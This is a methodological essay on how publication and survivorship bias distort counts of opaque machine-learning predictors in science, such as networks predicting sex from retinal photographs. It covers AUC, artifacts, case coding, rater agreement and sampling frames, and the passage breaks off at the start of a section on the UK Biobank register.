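# Reporting and survivorship bias in the record of explaining opaque scientific predictors

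## Opaque predictors and why their outcomes are hard to count

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes neural networks that researchers at Google trained on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks could then predict a patient's sex, among other things, from a new photograph. Eye specialists cannot do this. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), call a patient's sex "invisible to the expert human eye" in such photographs.

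A model of this kind is an opaque predictor. It predicts a label from scientific data, but when its makers publish it, nobody can say which features of the data it uses. Anyone with the file for the Google network could print all 22 million of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). But according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the mathematical expression of a trained network generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the thing it models, so a person who reads it does not learn how the parts combine to give the output. Whether this opacity is temporary is an open question. The philosophers Alvarado and Humphreys asked in 2017 whether some representations inside such models are "permanently unknowable", and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) returns to their question.

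Under the definition, a predictor counts if it was opaque when published, even if somebody explains it five years later. Removing predictors once they were explained would leave no explained cases to count.

Several things can happen to an opaque predictor after publication. Researchers may name its signal, which means finding a feature that people can describe and measure, such as the angle between two blood vessels, and showing that it carries the model's prediction. They may find that the predictor relies on an artifact of how the data were produced. It may fail when other people try it on new data. It may pass every such test and remain unexplained. Or it may receive no follow-up, meaning no later published attempt to replicate, validate or explain it. In that case, we don't know whether the predictor relies on a signal people could describe, an artifact or something they couldn't describe.

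The count matters because people cite these cases as evidence about how much of what models learn humans can come to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats that question as "load-bearing" for research into the inner workings of neural networks but offers no argument for the hopeful answer. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that there were no very compelling domains where models understand important things in ways people can't. A reader replied with the example of an opaque predictor, a network that uses electron-microscope images to identify which chemical messenger a nerve cell uses.

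### The basic terms

Published predictors nearly always come with a score, which for yes-or-no labels is usually the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The Google group's model had an AUC of 0.97 for sex, so given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would rank them correctly about 97 times in 100.

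Accuracy, the share of cases that a model labels correctly, is different from AUC. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a sex predictor, built with an automated tool and no programming, that had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports the Google group's AUC as an accuracy, stating that AI can predict sex from the retina with up to 97% accuracy. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) repeated the task and reports an accuracy of 82.9%. Comparing that with the 97% may make the repeat look worse than it was.

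The AUC can also be used to grade an explanation roughly by its recovered share, which is the part of the model's above-chance performance that the named signals reproduce on their own. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and the named signals alone reach 0.70, they recover 0.20 of the 0.40 above chance, or half.

Replication means repeating the analysis, or training a new model on the same task, to see whether the result recurs. Korot and colleagues did the simplest version, retraining their own model to identical specifications, and again got an AUC of 0.93. A weaker result in a replication does not always count against the original. In *Learning from small data*, Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) got an AUC of at most 0.72 for predicting sex, but they had about 2,500 photographs, while the Google group had well over a million.

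External validation is a harder test because it runs the trained model on data from a different place or population. Korot and colleagues trained a model on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on later photographs from that study to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and accuracy among the other patients was 85.4%. Even a real drop therefore needs interpreting, as does the term "validation". The Google group tested its model on what it called "two independent datasets". No patient from the smaller set was in the training data, but both sets came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so this was a weaker check than testing at a new hospital.

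Leakage occurs when a model gets information about the answer that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. Suppose a person's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set. The network may then get the label right by matching the person, without learning how men and women differ in general. To prevent this, Korot and colleagues kept all of each participant's photographs in one subset. They also acknowledged that some patients might be in both UK Biobank and the Moorfields set, since both are British and neither includes names, so an external test can leak too.

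An artifact is a signal that comes from how the data were collected or labelled, not from the thing under study. A team led by researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, deliberately produced an example by training networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoid beer or refried beans. The networks reached AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although a knee does not show whether someone eats beans. Medical Independent (2025) names differences in X-ray equipment as one of the confounding variables. Replication alone may miss this kind of error, because a new network trained on the same X-rays can find the same shortcut.

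Publication bias means that a result's chance of being published depends on what it shows. Korot and colleagues also tried to predict age and smoking. The age prediction failed, and the smoking prediction had an AUC of 0.64, against the Google group's 0.71. Both results appear in the limitations paragraph of a paper whose title mentions only sex, and a team that had tried age alone might well have had nothing to publish. Survivorship bias means judging a whole group from the members that stayed visible, as when an investor calculates the average return on funds from those still open, ignoring those that closed.

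Both biases can distort the base rate, the share of predictors in a defined group that end in a given outcome. An example is the share of medical-image predictors published in 2020 whose signal somebody had named by 2025. A sound estimate needs a sampling frame, a list from which to draw cases that the counter fixes before knowing how any of them turned out. The frame could be every qualifying paper in a chosen set of journals and years, but not a list of well-known examples.

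### A chain of filters

A predictor enters a count of explained and unexplained cases only after someone builds and publishes it, other researchers notice it, one of them follows it up, and the follow-up is published. Cases drop out at every step, some for reasons connected with their outcome.

Convenience affects which predictors get built in the first place. Delavari and colleagues say they chose sex as their test case because nearly every medical image collection records it and the two classes are about equal in size. Labels that are easy to obtain will therefore yield more predictors than labels that are hard to obtain, whatever the chances of explaining either. At the publication step, the outcome starts to matter directly. A team that discovers its own artifact before publishing will clean the data or abandon the project, and no one outside will know there was a case. A team that works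 out the signal before submitting will report a finding about biology. Its model was never opaque when published, so the definition excludes this success from the count.

Whether a prediction gets noticed depends on how surprising it is. Dieck and colleagues recall that the prediction of sex from retinal photographs "captivated the interest of many ophthalmologists", and the prediction of beer drinking from knee X-rays made the medical press. A model that predicts some blood value a few points better is less likely to attract such attention. The next step, follow-up, takes data, labour and some idea of where to start. Dieck and colleagues complained that the Google group had not shared its network for independent checking. The Google paper also offered clearer leads for some predictions than for others. For sex, the heat maps that mark the influential parts of a photograph mostly highlighted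 the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For body mass index and diastolic blood pressure they highlighted no particular anatomy, so a researcher choosing which prediction to explain would have had a reason to skip those two.

A follow-up study also gets published only if its researchers think it is worth writing up and an editor accepts it. A study that identifies the feature a model uses can make a paper, as can one showing that the model was detecting which scanner was used. A study that searched for a year without finding an explanation is harder to publish. Dieck and colleagues did publish a rejected hypothesis, about the X chromosome, but in a letter that also reported a positive result on the angles between vessels. A rejected hypothesis without an accompanying positive result may go unpublished.

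Let *p* be the true share of predictors with a given outcome, and *s* the chance that a predictor with that outcome passes every step in the chain. The share of that outcome among visible cases is then *p* × *s*, divided by the sum of *p* × *s* over all the outcomes. If *s* is the same for every outcome, it cancels, and the visible cases give the true shares (apart from sampling noise) even when 19 predictors in 20 have disappeared. If *s* differs between outcomes, the visible shares are biased, and small differences compound along the chain. For example, if an explained predictor is one and a half times as likely as an unexplained one to pass each of three steps, it is about 3.4 times as likely to pass all three.

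### Two suspicions and a rival

The chain gives reason to suspect that the published record over-represents successful explanations and dramatic artifacts, because both make good stories and give a follow-up paper something definite to conclude. Reading many successful explanations suggests that opaque predictors can be understood with enough effort, while reading many artifacts, such as models that predict beer drinking from knee X-rays, suggests that surprising predictors are mostly spurious. Either way, the reader underrates predictors that are sound but that nobody can explain.

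It also gives grounds for suspecting that researchers don't follow up on unexplained predictors, but that claim needs its own evidence. Explanations could be over-represented because many people try and the failed attempts stay unpublished, or because hardly anyone tries unless the answer looks near. A count of published follow-ups cannot distinguish these possibilities, which imply quite different things about how hard explanation is.

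Striking unexplained cases may also attract more follow-up than ordinary ones, which would work against both of these effects. Predicting sex from retinal photographs is the obvious example. Besides the groups already named, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues tried it on 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of eye patients in Bern (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, 2021), and Betzler, Yang and colleagues tried it on 172,170 photographs of adults in Singapore (*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, 2021). In March 2026, Yamashita and colleagues still described the features behind the prediction as elusive. If this pattern is general, a tally of well-studied cases will include too many famous unexplained ones.

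The invented numbers below show how far apart the two errors can be. The second column shows how thorough investigation of all 100 opaque predictors would sort them. The other columns give the cases that a reader of the literature would see.

| Outcome under full investigation | All 100 predictors | Visible if the suspicions hold | Visible if the rival holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal named | 20 | 10 | 4 |
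| Artifact | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Fails on new data | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds up unexplained | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 25 |

The true share of sound but unexplained predictors is 40% in both scenarios, but counting only the visible cases would give 20% under the suspicions and 60% under the rival. The truth could also be a mix of the two, in which a few famous mysteries attract a lot of attention while dozens of duller ones get no further study. Reading more about the 25 visible cases would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how many of the other 75 are of each kind. Finding those requires a list compiled without regard to how the cases ended.

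## Deciding what counts as a case and what counts as an outcome

An entry on such a list could be a paper, a trained model or a task, meaning one label predicted from one kind of data, such as sex from retinal photographs. Suppose a list covers ten tasks. Nine of them have one paper and one model each, and the tenth has five papers covering 12 models in total. If researchers have explained the models for the first nine tasks but none for the tenth, the unexplained share is 1 in 10 tasks (10%), 5 in 14 papers (36%) or 12 in 21 models (57%).

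Counting papers or models gives extra weight to popular tasks, and a task may be popular because nobody can explain it. Reviews of medical trials face a similar problem when one study produces several reports. In Chapter 5 of the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide for such reviews, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) count each study once but keep the extra reports because they may hold useful details. A tally of opaque predictors can likewise count each task once. The earliest paper on a task opens the case, and later papers on that task add evidence about it.

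One paper can also contain several cases. The Google group predicted sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index from the same photographs, and a single verdict on the paper would have to cover all four predictions.

Treating each task as one case has drawbacks too. Someone has to decide whether predicting sex from retinal photographs and predicting it from cross-sectional scans of the retina are one task or two, and should do so before looking at outcomes. Two models for one task may also rely on different things, for instance if one network uses anatomy and another uses traces of the scanner. The coder (the person who assigns each case to a category) should therefore keep a separate record for each model and set a rule in advance for combining them. Counting analyses separately makes sense when the question is how well researchers did each one. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*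 rates every model development and every external validation separately.

The coder also needs a rule for choosing one score when a paper reports several. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set such a rule in advance for their review of 57 studies, *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities*. They took the AUC of the model that each paper's authors presented as their main or best. If there was none, they used an AUC from external validation, and if that was also missing, the highest reported AUC. For opaque predictors it would be safer to put external validation first, since authors can choose their main model after seeing which one scored best.

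### Two questions for each case

For each predictor, the coder asks whether the performance holds on new data and whether anyone has named the signal. The possible answers to the first question are yes, no, untested and cannot tell, and the second needs a longer list.

| Answer to "Has anyone named the signal?" | When the coder uses it |
|---|---|
| Yes, a known feature | Experts had already linked the feature to the label when the model came out |
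| Yes, a new feature | Nobody had published the link before |
| Yes, an artifact | The signal comes from how researchers collected or labelled the data |
| Partly | The named signals reproduce only some of the model's performance |
| No, despite a search | Somebody published an attempt that found no adequate signal |
| No published search | Others may have replicated or validated the model, but nobody reports trying to explain it |

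A predictor with no follow-up gets the code "Not followed up", separate from "No, despite a search", because only a failed search is evidence that explanation is hard. Li and colleagues recommend closed questions like these, with options for "not reported" and "cannot tell" so that no answer is left blank, and a trial run of the form before coding starts.

Asking the questions separately allows for combinations that a single list of outcomes would hide. For example, a model that relies on an artifact can pass a test at a new hospital if that hospital's data contain the same artifact, while one that relies on real anatomy can fail there because the hospital uses a different camera.

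Anyone compiling a tally must also decide how to count artifacts. Finding that a network identifies beer drinkers from knee X-rays by differences in the equipment would explain what the network uses but teach people nothing about knees. In the earlier invented set of 100 predictors, full investigation found 20 ordinary named signals, 20 artifacts, 20 failures on new data and 40 sound but unexplained predictors. People found out what the model uses in 40% of cases, counting artifacts as explained, but learned something about the object of study in only 20%. Leaving out the artifacts and failures gives 20 of 60, or 33%. Anyone publishing a tally should state which of these shares it reports and give the number of artifacts separately, so that readers can work out the others.

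### Measuring how much of the signal has a name

For "Partly" the coder needs a measure, and the recovered share supplies one:

recovered share = (AUC of named signals − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of model − 0.5)

If the model has an AUC of 0.90 and the named signals have an AUC of 0.74, the signals' share of the model's performance above the chance level of 0.5 is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60. The cutoff between "Partly" and "Yes" is a convention. A tally can set it at 0.8, for example, but should publish the shares so that others can apply a different cutoff.

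*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure closely related to the recovered share, called the completeness score. To calculate it, researchers subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both the accuracy achievable with the named concepts alone and the model's accuracy, then divide the first result by the second. The concepts pass through the later layers of the model under study, whereas the recovered share usually comes from a separate, simpler model trained on measured features. The recovered share is easier to calculate from published figures, but it is weaker evidence about the original model because the simpler model may reach its score in a different way.

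Subtracting the chance level makes a large difference to the share of a model's accuracy that an explanation recovers. *GCExplainer (2021)* describes a way to find the concepts behind networks that work on graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. In predicting which molecules cause mutations, the concepts scored 0.713 and the model's accuracy was 0.869. The paper compares the two numbers directly, so the score seems to be an ordinary accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives 0.82. If guessing is right half the time, subtracting 0.5 from each number first gives 0.213 ÷ 0.369, or 0.58.

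The ratio can mislead when the two AUCs come from different test sets. Suppose the model scores 0.90 on patients from its own hospital and 0.80 on patients elsewhere, where the named signals score 0.74. The share is 0.60 if calculated from the model's score at its own hospital, but 0.80 if calculated from its score on the same patients as the signals. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors when the model is weak. For a model with an AUC of 0.60, an error of 0.02 in the signals' AUC changes the share by 0.20.

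Correlation between features can inflate the share of performance credited to one of them. If the network uses the size of the optic disc, and disc size is correlated with the width of the blood vessels, vessel width alone will recover part of the performance even if the network ignores it. Shares for correlated features also cannot be added together. Two features that each recover 0.5 may recover only 0.6 together.

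The share can also understate what a researcher has found, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows. If the label is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, knowing only one feature is no better than guessing, so its share is 0, while knowing both gives a share of 1. The same holds for any number of features combined in this way, so a researcher could name nine of ten relevant features and still get a share of 0. A low share therefore means that the list is incomplete, but some of the features on it may still be right. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks (2022)* describes the more familiar situation, in which researchers find several concepts mildly related to the prediction and miss the main one.

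### Ranking the evidence for an explanation

Published explanations often rest on weaker evidence than a recovered share. The weakest common kind is a heat map. The Google group's maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, but the relevant property could have been the disc's size, its colour or the vessels that cross it. The map may not even reflect the model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, discuss a demonstration that heat maps can look very like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. They recommend scrambling the network's parameters and drawing the map again. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on anything the network learned. This is a minimum test, and a map that passes it may still be wrong.

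A measured difference between groups is better, because someone has at least described a feature and measured it. But large samples make tiny differences detectable. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is highly statistically significant, yet for bell-shaped measurements it gives an AUC of only about 0.53. That difference could not account for a model with an AUC of 0.97.

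If a simple model built on the named features matches the network's score on the same test set, the features carry enough information to reach that score, but the network may reach it differently. Comparing the two models' outputs case by case, a check Nauta and colleagues list as "fidelity", helps here. Two models that make the same mistakes on the same patients are more likely to be using the same information than two models that only have equal AUCs.

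Researchers can test the network itself by altering the feature in an image, keeping everything else as constant as they can, and seeing whether the prediction changes. If widening the vessels reliably moves the output towards "male", the network uses vessel width or something that the edit changed along with it. But an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may be responding to that difference.

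Teaching people to do the task ranks highest because it tests whether humans can use the explanation. Researchers show people the feature, then ask them to label new images without the model's help. People may succeed even if the network uses a different cue, so the most convincing case combines teaching with an intervention. Failure is harder to interpret because people can fail to learn from a true explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, researchers gave 200 participants explanations of a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series, with four levels of correctness from 55% to 100%. Even when the explanations were entirely correct, only some participants predicted the decisions well above chance.

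Under the definition of a named signal, a heat map or a group difference alone is not enough for a "Yes", because neither shows that the feature accounts for the prediction. A matching simple model is a reasonable minimum, and a stricter coder could also require an intervention. If the form records the best evidence available for each case, readers can apply either standard.

### Why the coder cannot rely on a paper's own claim

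Reviews show that researchers often publish explanations of models without testing them much. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers from leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. A third gave only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Papers that measured only one property of their explanations often measured agreement with what people already believed. That is a poor test for an opaque predictor because nobody knows beforehand what the right explanation looks like.

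Testing with people does not seem to have become more common since. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects what the predictor does, in 56%. These figures are approximate, because the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. A 12% error rate on the question about user studies could badly distort the 11% figure.

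Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower number. Their keyword search returned 18,254 papers, of which 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. They read those 253 and found that 128 had done so, or 0.7% of the total. They would have missed any paper that didn't mention its user study in the title or abstract, so the true share is probably higher. Their reading of the 253 is more useful to someone coding papers, because 109 (46%) of the 237 that were on topic had run no test with people, although their wording suggested one. In some of the 128 that had, the researchers asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

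User studies also vary in quality. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* analyses 607 papers with user studies and finds that most lack a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about the model. In medical imaging, the studies tend to be small. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a review in which the average study had 8.3 participants and the largest had 21, though they found two larger ones.

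Most of these papers propose general methods, and few try to explain a particular scientific predictor, so their percentages do not carry over directly. But people who follow up a predictor borrow these methods and may not check them either. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Eight either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. A coder should therefore grade the experiments that a paper reports and record the paper's own conclusion in a separate column. Comparing the columns would show how often researchers call a model explained on the basis of a heat map.

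### Two readers and their agreement

Grading takes judgement, but errors are common even in copying plain facts from papers. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found error rates of up to 50% in the studies they reviewed. According to *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews*, one person extracting data alone can make 21% more errors than two working independently. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* reports earlier findings that double extraction reduces errors somewhat, while the reviewer's experience makes no apparent difference. Sources disagree about how much such errors affect the final results of medical reviews. In a tally, though, each wrong code moves a whole case from one category to another, and the rare categories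 may have only a few cases.

Two people should therefore code every case without seeing each other's answers. If the list is too long, the second can code a random sample, as in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, where a second reviewer rated 78 of 378 analyses. Another person can also prepare extracts with the methods and results but without the abstract, the discussion or the authors' names, so that the coders do not see the authors' verdict before forming their own. The coder who judges whether performance holds on new data does not need to know whether anyone has named the signal. Blinding will fail for famous cases, because most coders would recognize them from the task alone.

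Training helps raters agree. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2023), six people rated 42 studies with a standard checklist for flaws in prediction research. For the first 20 studies they had only the checklist's published instructions, and their agreement on the overall rating was 0.07 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their disagreements and wrote a manual with specific rules, and agreement on the remaining 22 studies was about 0.48. Agreement was highest on whether the original researchers had defined and measured the outcome properly, which had clear criteria. Before training, it was low on the quality of the statistical analysis, which takes more expertise to judge. Coders of opaque predictors will probably also disagree more about whether someone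 has named a signal than about whether a score held up.

Reporting the percentage of cases on which coders agreed is not enough, because they can often agree by chance when most cases belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. In one part of their assessment, Chen and colleagues had raw agreement of 98.25% (56 of 57 studies) but a kappa of only 0.66. Those numbers would fit one reader putting a single study in the rare category and the other putting two there. Chance alone would then have produced about 95% agreement, leaving little room for agreement beyond chance. Kaiser and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1 because it is less sensitive to this imbalance.

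A tally of opaque predictors may well be just as lopsided if most cases turn out to have no follow-up. It should report raw agreement and a corrected statistic for each of the two questions, calculated from the codes the readers assigned before discussing them, and repeat both figures for the followed-up cases alone. Two readers who trained together can make the same mistake, so agreement does not make the codes correct, and Kaiser and colleagues warn that another group might apply the same checklist differently. Both sets of codes are worth publishing in full. If one reader's codes put the explained share at 12% and the other's at 20%, the gap is part of the uncertainty in the base rate.

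## Counting the predictors that exist and those anyone followed up

Suppose someone lists ten well-known opaque predictors and finds that researchers have explained six of them. The list doesn't show how many opaque predictors exist in total. If only 12 exist, the explained share of them all must be between 50% and 67%. If 1,000 exist, it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, and adding an eleventh well-known case would barely narrow that range.

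A sampling frame supplies the missing denominator. Researchers must fix the frame before the outcomes are known and give every predictor in the group of interest a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances needn't be equal, because researchers can correct for known differences.

Reviews often have good reasons to include only predictors that someone followed up. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) reviewed models that predict how patients with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders will respond to treatment. It included only studies that tested a model externally, which left 28 studies from 2,389 search results. The review can show how well such models perform, but not what share of all models are tested externally.

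### A worked example from medicine

Clinical prediction models combine several facts about a patient to estimate the chance that they have a disease or will develop one. Many are short formulas, and so not opaque, but researchers have already counted these models in the way that opaque predictors need to be counted. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated how many articles across medicine have presented a new one.

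The team searched PubMed and Embase, two medical literature databases, for 1995 to 2020. Their search terms, which Ingui and Rogers had developed earlier, combined words such as "predict" with "risk" or "model". The search returned 5,727,643 records, most of them irrelevant. The team drew 410 records at random from each of the 26 years, 10,660 in all. Six reviewers working in pairs screened the titles and abstracts, and two researchers read the full text of the likely candidates. They found 222 articles that developed a model. Of these, 109 used regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a weight, and 113 used other methods, such as machine learning.

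The estimate for a given year comes from this formula:

development articles = (articles found ÷ records screened) × search hits × (1 ÷ search sensitivity)

Search sensitivity is the share of relevant articles that the search catches. An earlier test put it at 98.2%. Dividing by it accounts for the articles that the search missed.

Applying the formula to the 26-year totals gives 222 ÷ 10,660, or 2.08%, of 5,727,643 records, which is about 121,000 articles after the correction for sensitivity. Arshi and colleagues estimate 147,714 articles, with a 95% confidence interval of 125,201 to 170,226, so the figure from the totals is below the interval.

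The gap arises because the team sampled the same number of records from every year, so pooling the samples gives too little weight to the years with far more hits. Suppose a search returns 100,000 records for an early year, 1% of them development articles, and 400,000 for a late year, 3% of them development articles. The true total is 1,000 plus 12,000, or 13,000. Pooling equal samples from the two years gives a share of 2%, and 2% of 500,000 is only 10,000.

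Arshi and colleagues avoided this by weighting each year's share by its number of hits, which is equivalent to estimating each year separately and adding up the estimates. Weighting raised their total, so development articles must have made up a larger share of the records in years with more hits. The error without weighting could be larger for opaque predictors because deep learning is recent, so most cases probably fall in the last few years of any search.

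The search terms date from before machine learning became popular, so their sensitivity for newer models may be lower than 98.2%. Screening more records would not resolve this uncertainty, and the team therefore describes its figures as a possible lower bound. If the sensitivity were 91.5%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the estimate would rise to about 158,500.

The team's total of about 248,000 articles up to 2024 is less certain. They fitted a growth curve to the sampled years and extended it back to 1950 and forward to 2024, so roughly 100,000 of those articles fall in years from which they screened no records.

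### How many models anyone tests again

The same sample contained 48 articles that reported an external validation, which scales up to an estimated 36,394 articles. That is about one validation article for every four development articles, but this does not mean that a quarter of models get validated. Several articles may test the same model, and one article can both develop a model and validate it. Finding a follow-up rate requires starting from particular models and searching for later studies that tested each one.

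In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015), Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues looked for external validations of 127 models developed before 2010. They found at least one for 32 models (25%), and one by entirely different authors for 22 (17%). The probability that different authors would validate a model within five years was 16%.

Arshi's group had registered a plan to follow up its own sample and published the results in the same year as the count, in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025). In February 2022 the group searched two citation databases for publications citing the 109 regression articles. Among 5,821 citing publications, it found 66 external validations, which covered 18 of the 109 articles (17%). Independent researchers had contributed to the validation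 of ten of those 18.

Some of the 109 articles were little more than a year old at the time of the search, so their models had had less time to be validated. A Kaplan-Meier analysis allowed for this by counting each model only for the years in which a validation could have been observed. It estimated the probability of external validation at 13% within five years and 16% within ten (confidence interval 8% to 23%). Only one article had a model whose effect on patient care had been examined in a published study.

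The group also asked each model's authors whether doctors had used it. Authors replied for 34 articles and reported clinical use for 17 of them, or half, but those whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply. If none of the other 75 articles had led to a model in use, the share would be 16%. Only four of the 17 models in use had an external validation after publication. A model without published follow-up may therefore still be in use, and its users may know things about it that never appear in a journal.

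Jong Wook Ban reports in a conference abstract that 29 of 125 rules for predicting cardiovascular risk had an independent external validation, with a median follow-up of almost ten years. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* covers 101 models, 20 of which had an external validation of any kind.

| Models | Number | Externally validated by anyone | Externally validated by other researchers |
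|---|---|---|---|
| Siontis and colleagues: selected models from before 2010 | 127 | 25% | 17% |
| Arshi and colleagues: random sample of articles, 1995–2020 | 109 | 23% | 9% |
| Ban: cardiovascular risk rules | 125 | not given | 23% |
| *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* | 101 | 20% | not given |

The 23% for Arshi and colleagues includes validations in the original article, so it exceeds the 17% that had one later. The random sample has the lowest rate of validation by other researchers. Arshi and colleagues compare their ten-year figure of 16% with the 38% from Siontis and colleagues, and note that their own articles were randomly selected, more recent and based on fewer patients. A hand-picked set may well contain more models that somebody found interesting enough to test.

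Follow-up is also concentrated on a few models. One model in the random sample accounts for 25 of the 66 validation articles. Among the 20 gastric cancer models with an external validation, 15 had only one, and two had more than five. Someone reading validation papers would keep seeing the same models and could easily conclude that researchers test most models.

### Adapting the design to opaque predictors

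Arshi and colleagues included only models that predict a health outcome. A network that predicts sex from a retinal photograph, or beer drinking from a knee X-ray, would probably not have qualified. A count of opaque predictors needs its own inclusion rule, which could require that experts cannot make the same prediction from the same data. Coders would often have to read the full text to apply this rule, because an abstract may report a high score but not whether anyone can explain it. A search limited to medical databases would also miss most predictors in physics, astronomy and ecology.

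The work needed to count opaque, surprising predictors depends on how rare they are. Arshi and colleagues screened 48 records for every development article they found. If one prediction model in 50 is both opaque and surprising, finding one would mean screening about 2,400 records, and finding 100 would mean screening about 240,000. That would take two readers 8,000 hours in total if each spent a minute on every record. The one in 50 is a guess, and even informed guesses can be far off. Arshi and colleagues expected from earlier tests of the search terms that 2,860 records would yield 100 regression articles, but they ended up screening nearly four times as many.

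A hundred predictors would still be a small sample. If 16 of them had a follow-up, only those 16 could be sorted by outcome. If five of the 16 turned out to have a named signal, the 95% confidence interval for their share of the hundred would run from about 2% to 11%.

Sorting the records first would save much of the reading. Suppose a search returns a million records, 400 of which describe opaque predictors, and a simple program picks out 20,000 likely records that contain 300 of the 400. Reading a third of those 20,000 would turn up about 100 cases. The other 980,000 records still need to be sampled, because the cases the program misses may differ from those it catches. An unglamorous paper that doesn't mention deep learning in its abstract may be both harder to detect and less likely to attract a follow-up. A random sample of 9,800 of the remaining records would contain one case on average,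 and each case found would have to represent 100. The estimate for the remaining records could therefore easily be 0, 100 or 200, depending on chance.

### Narrower frames

Another way to reduce the work is to count only the predictors in every article that a few chosen journals published over five years. These articles are easy to list completely, and two people could screen them in weeks. But prominent journals are likely to publish the predictors that other researchers notice, so their follow-up rate would probably overstate the rate for predictors elsewhere.

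Restricting the frame to one kind of data reduces the variety that coders must understand. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* (Yang, Kors and colleagues, 2022) covered only models built on electronic health records and found 422 studies with 579 models from 2009 to 2019. About 10% of the models were externally validated in the same paper. For opaque predictors, a frame could cover all models trained on retinal photographs, and coders would soon learn the anatomy and the usual artifacts. However, the retina's vessels and disc are easy to see and measure, so these models may be easier to explain than models trained on gene activity or brain waves.

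Both of these frames start from published articles, so they leave out unpublished work. The register kept by UK Biobank, the British health study, starts earlier, when a project is approved. Researchers must apply to use the study's data, and *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues, 2019) reports that UK Biobank publishes a plain-language summary of every application it approves. It approved 99% of applications that asked only for data, so selection at that stage was slight. By 2019 it had received more than 1,500 applications. Anyone can now search the register by disease area or year of approval.

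Under UK Biobank's *Your responsibilities as a researcher*, researchers must use "all reasonable endeavours" to publish, and should do so within six months of completing a project. UK Biobank's rules also require them to return the main variables they derived from bulk data, along with the code, within 12 months of the project's end. If researchers comply, even a project with a disappointing result should leave a record.

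The UK Biobank entry for the project behind the Google group's paper, application 17643, shows how someone could use these records to count predictors. The project requested data on all 67,711 people with retinal images, and the entry lists four returned results: the paper on cardiovascular risk factors and three others, on glaucoma referral, refractive error (the need for glasses) and anaemia. These predictors share the same images, team and perhaps artifacts, so someone who samples projects should not treat them as four independent observations.

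The register has weaknesses as a frame:

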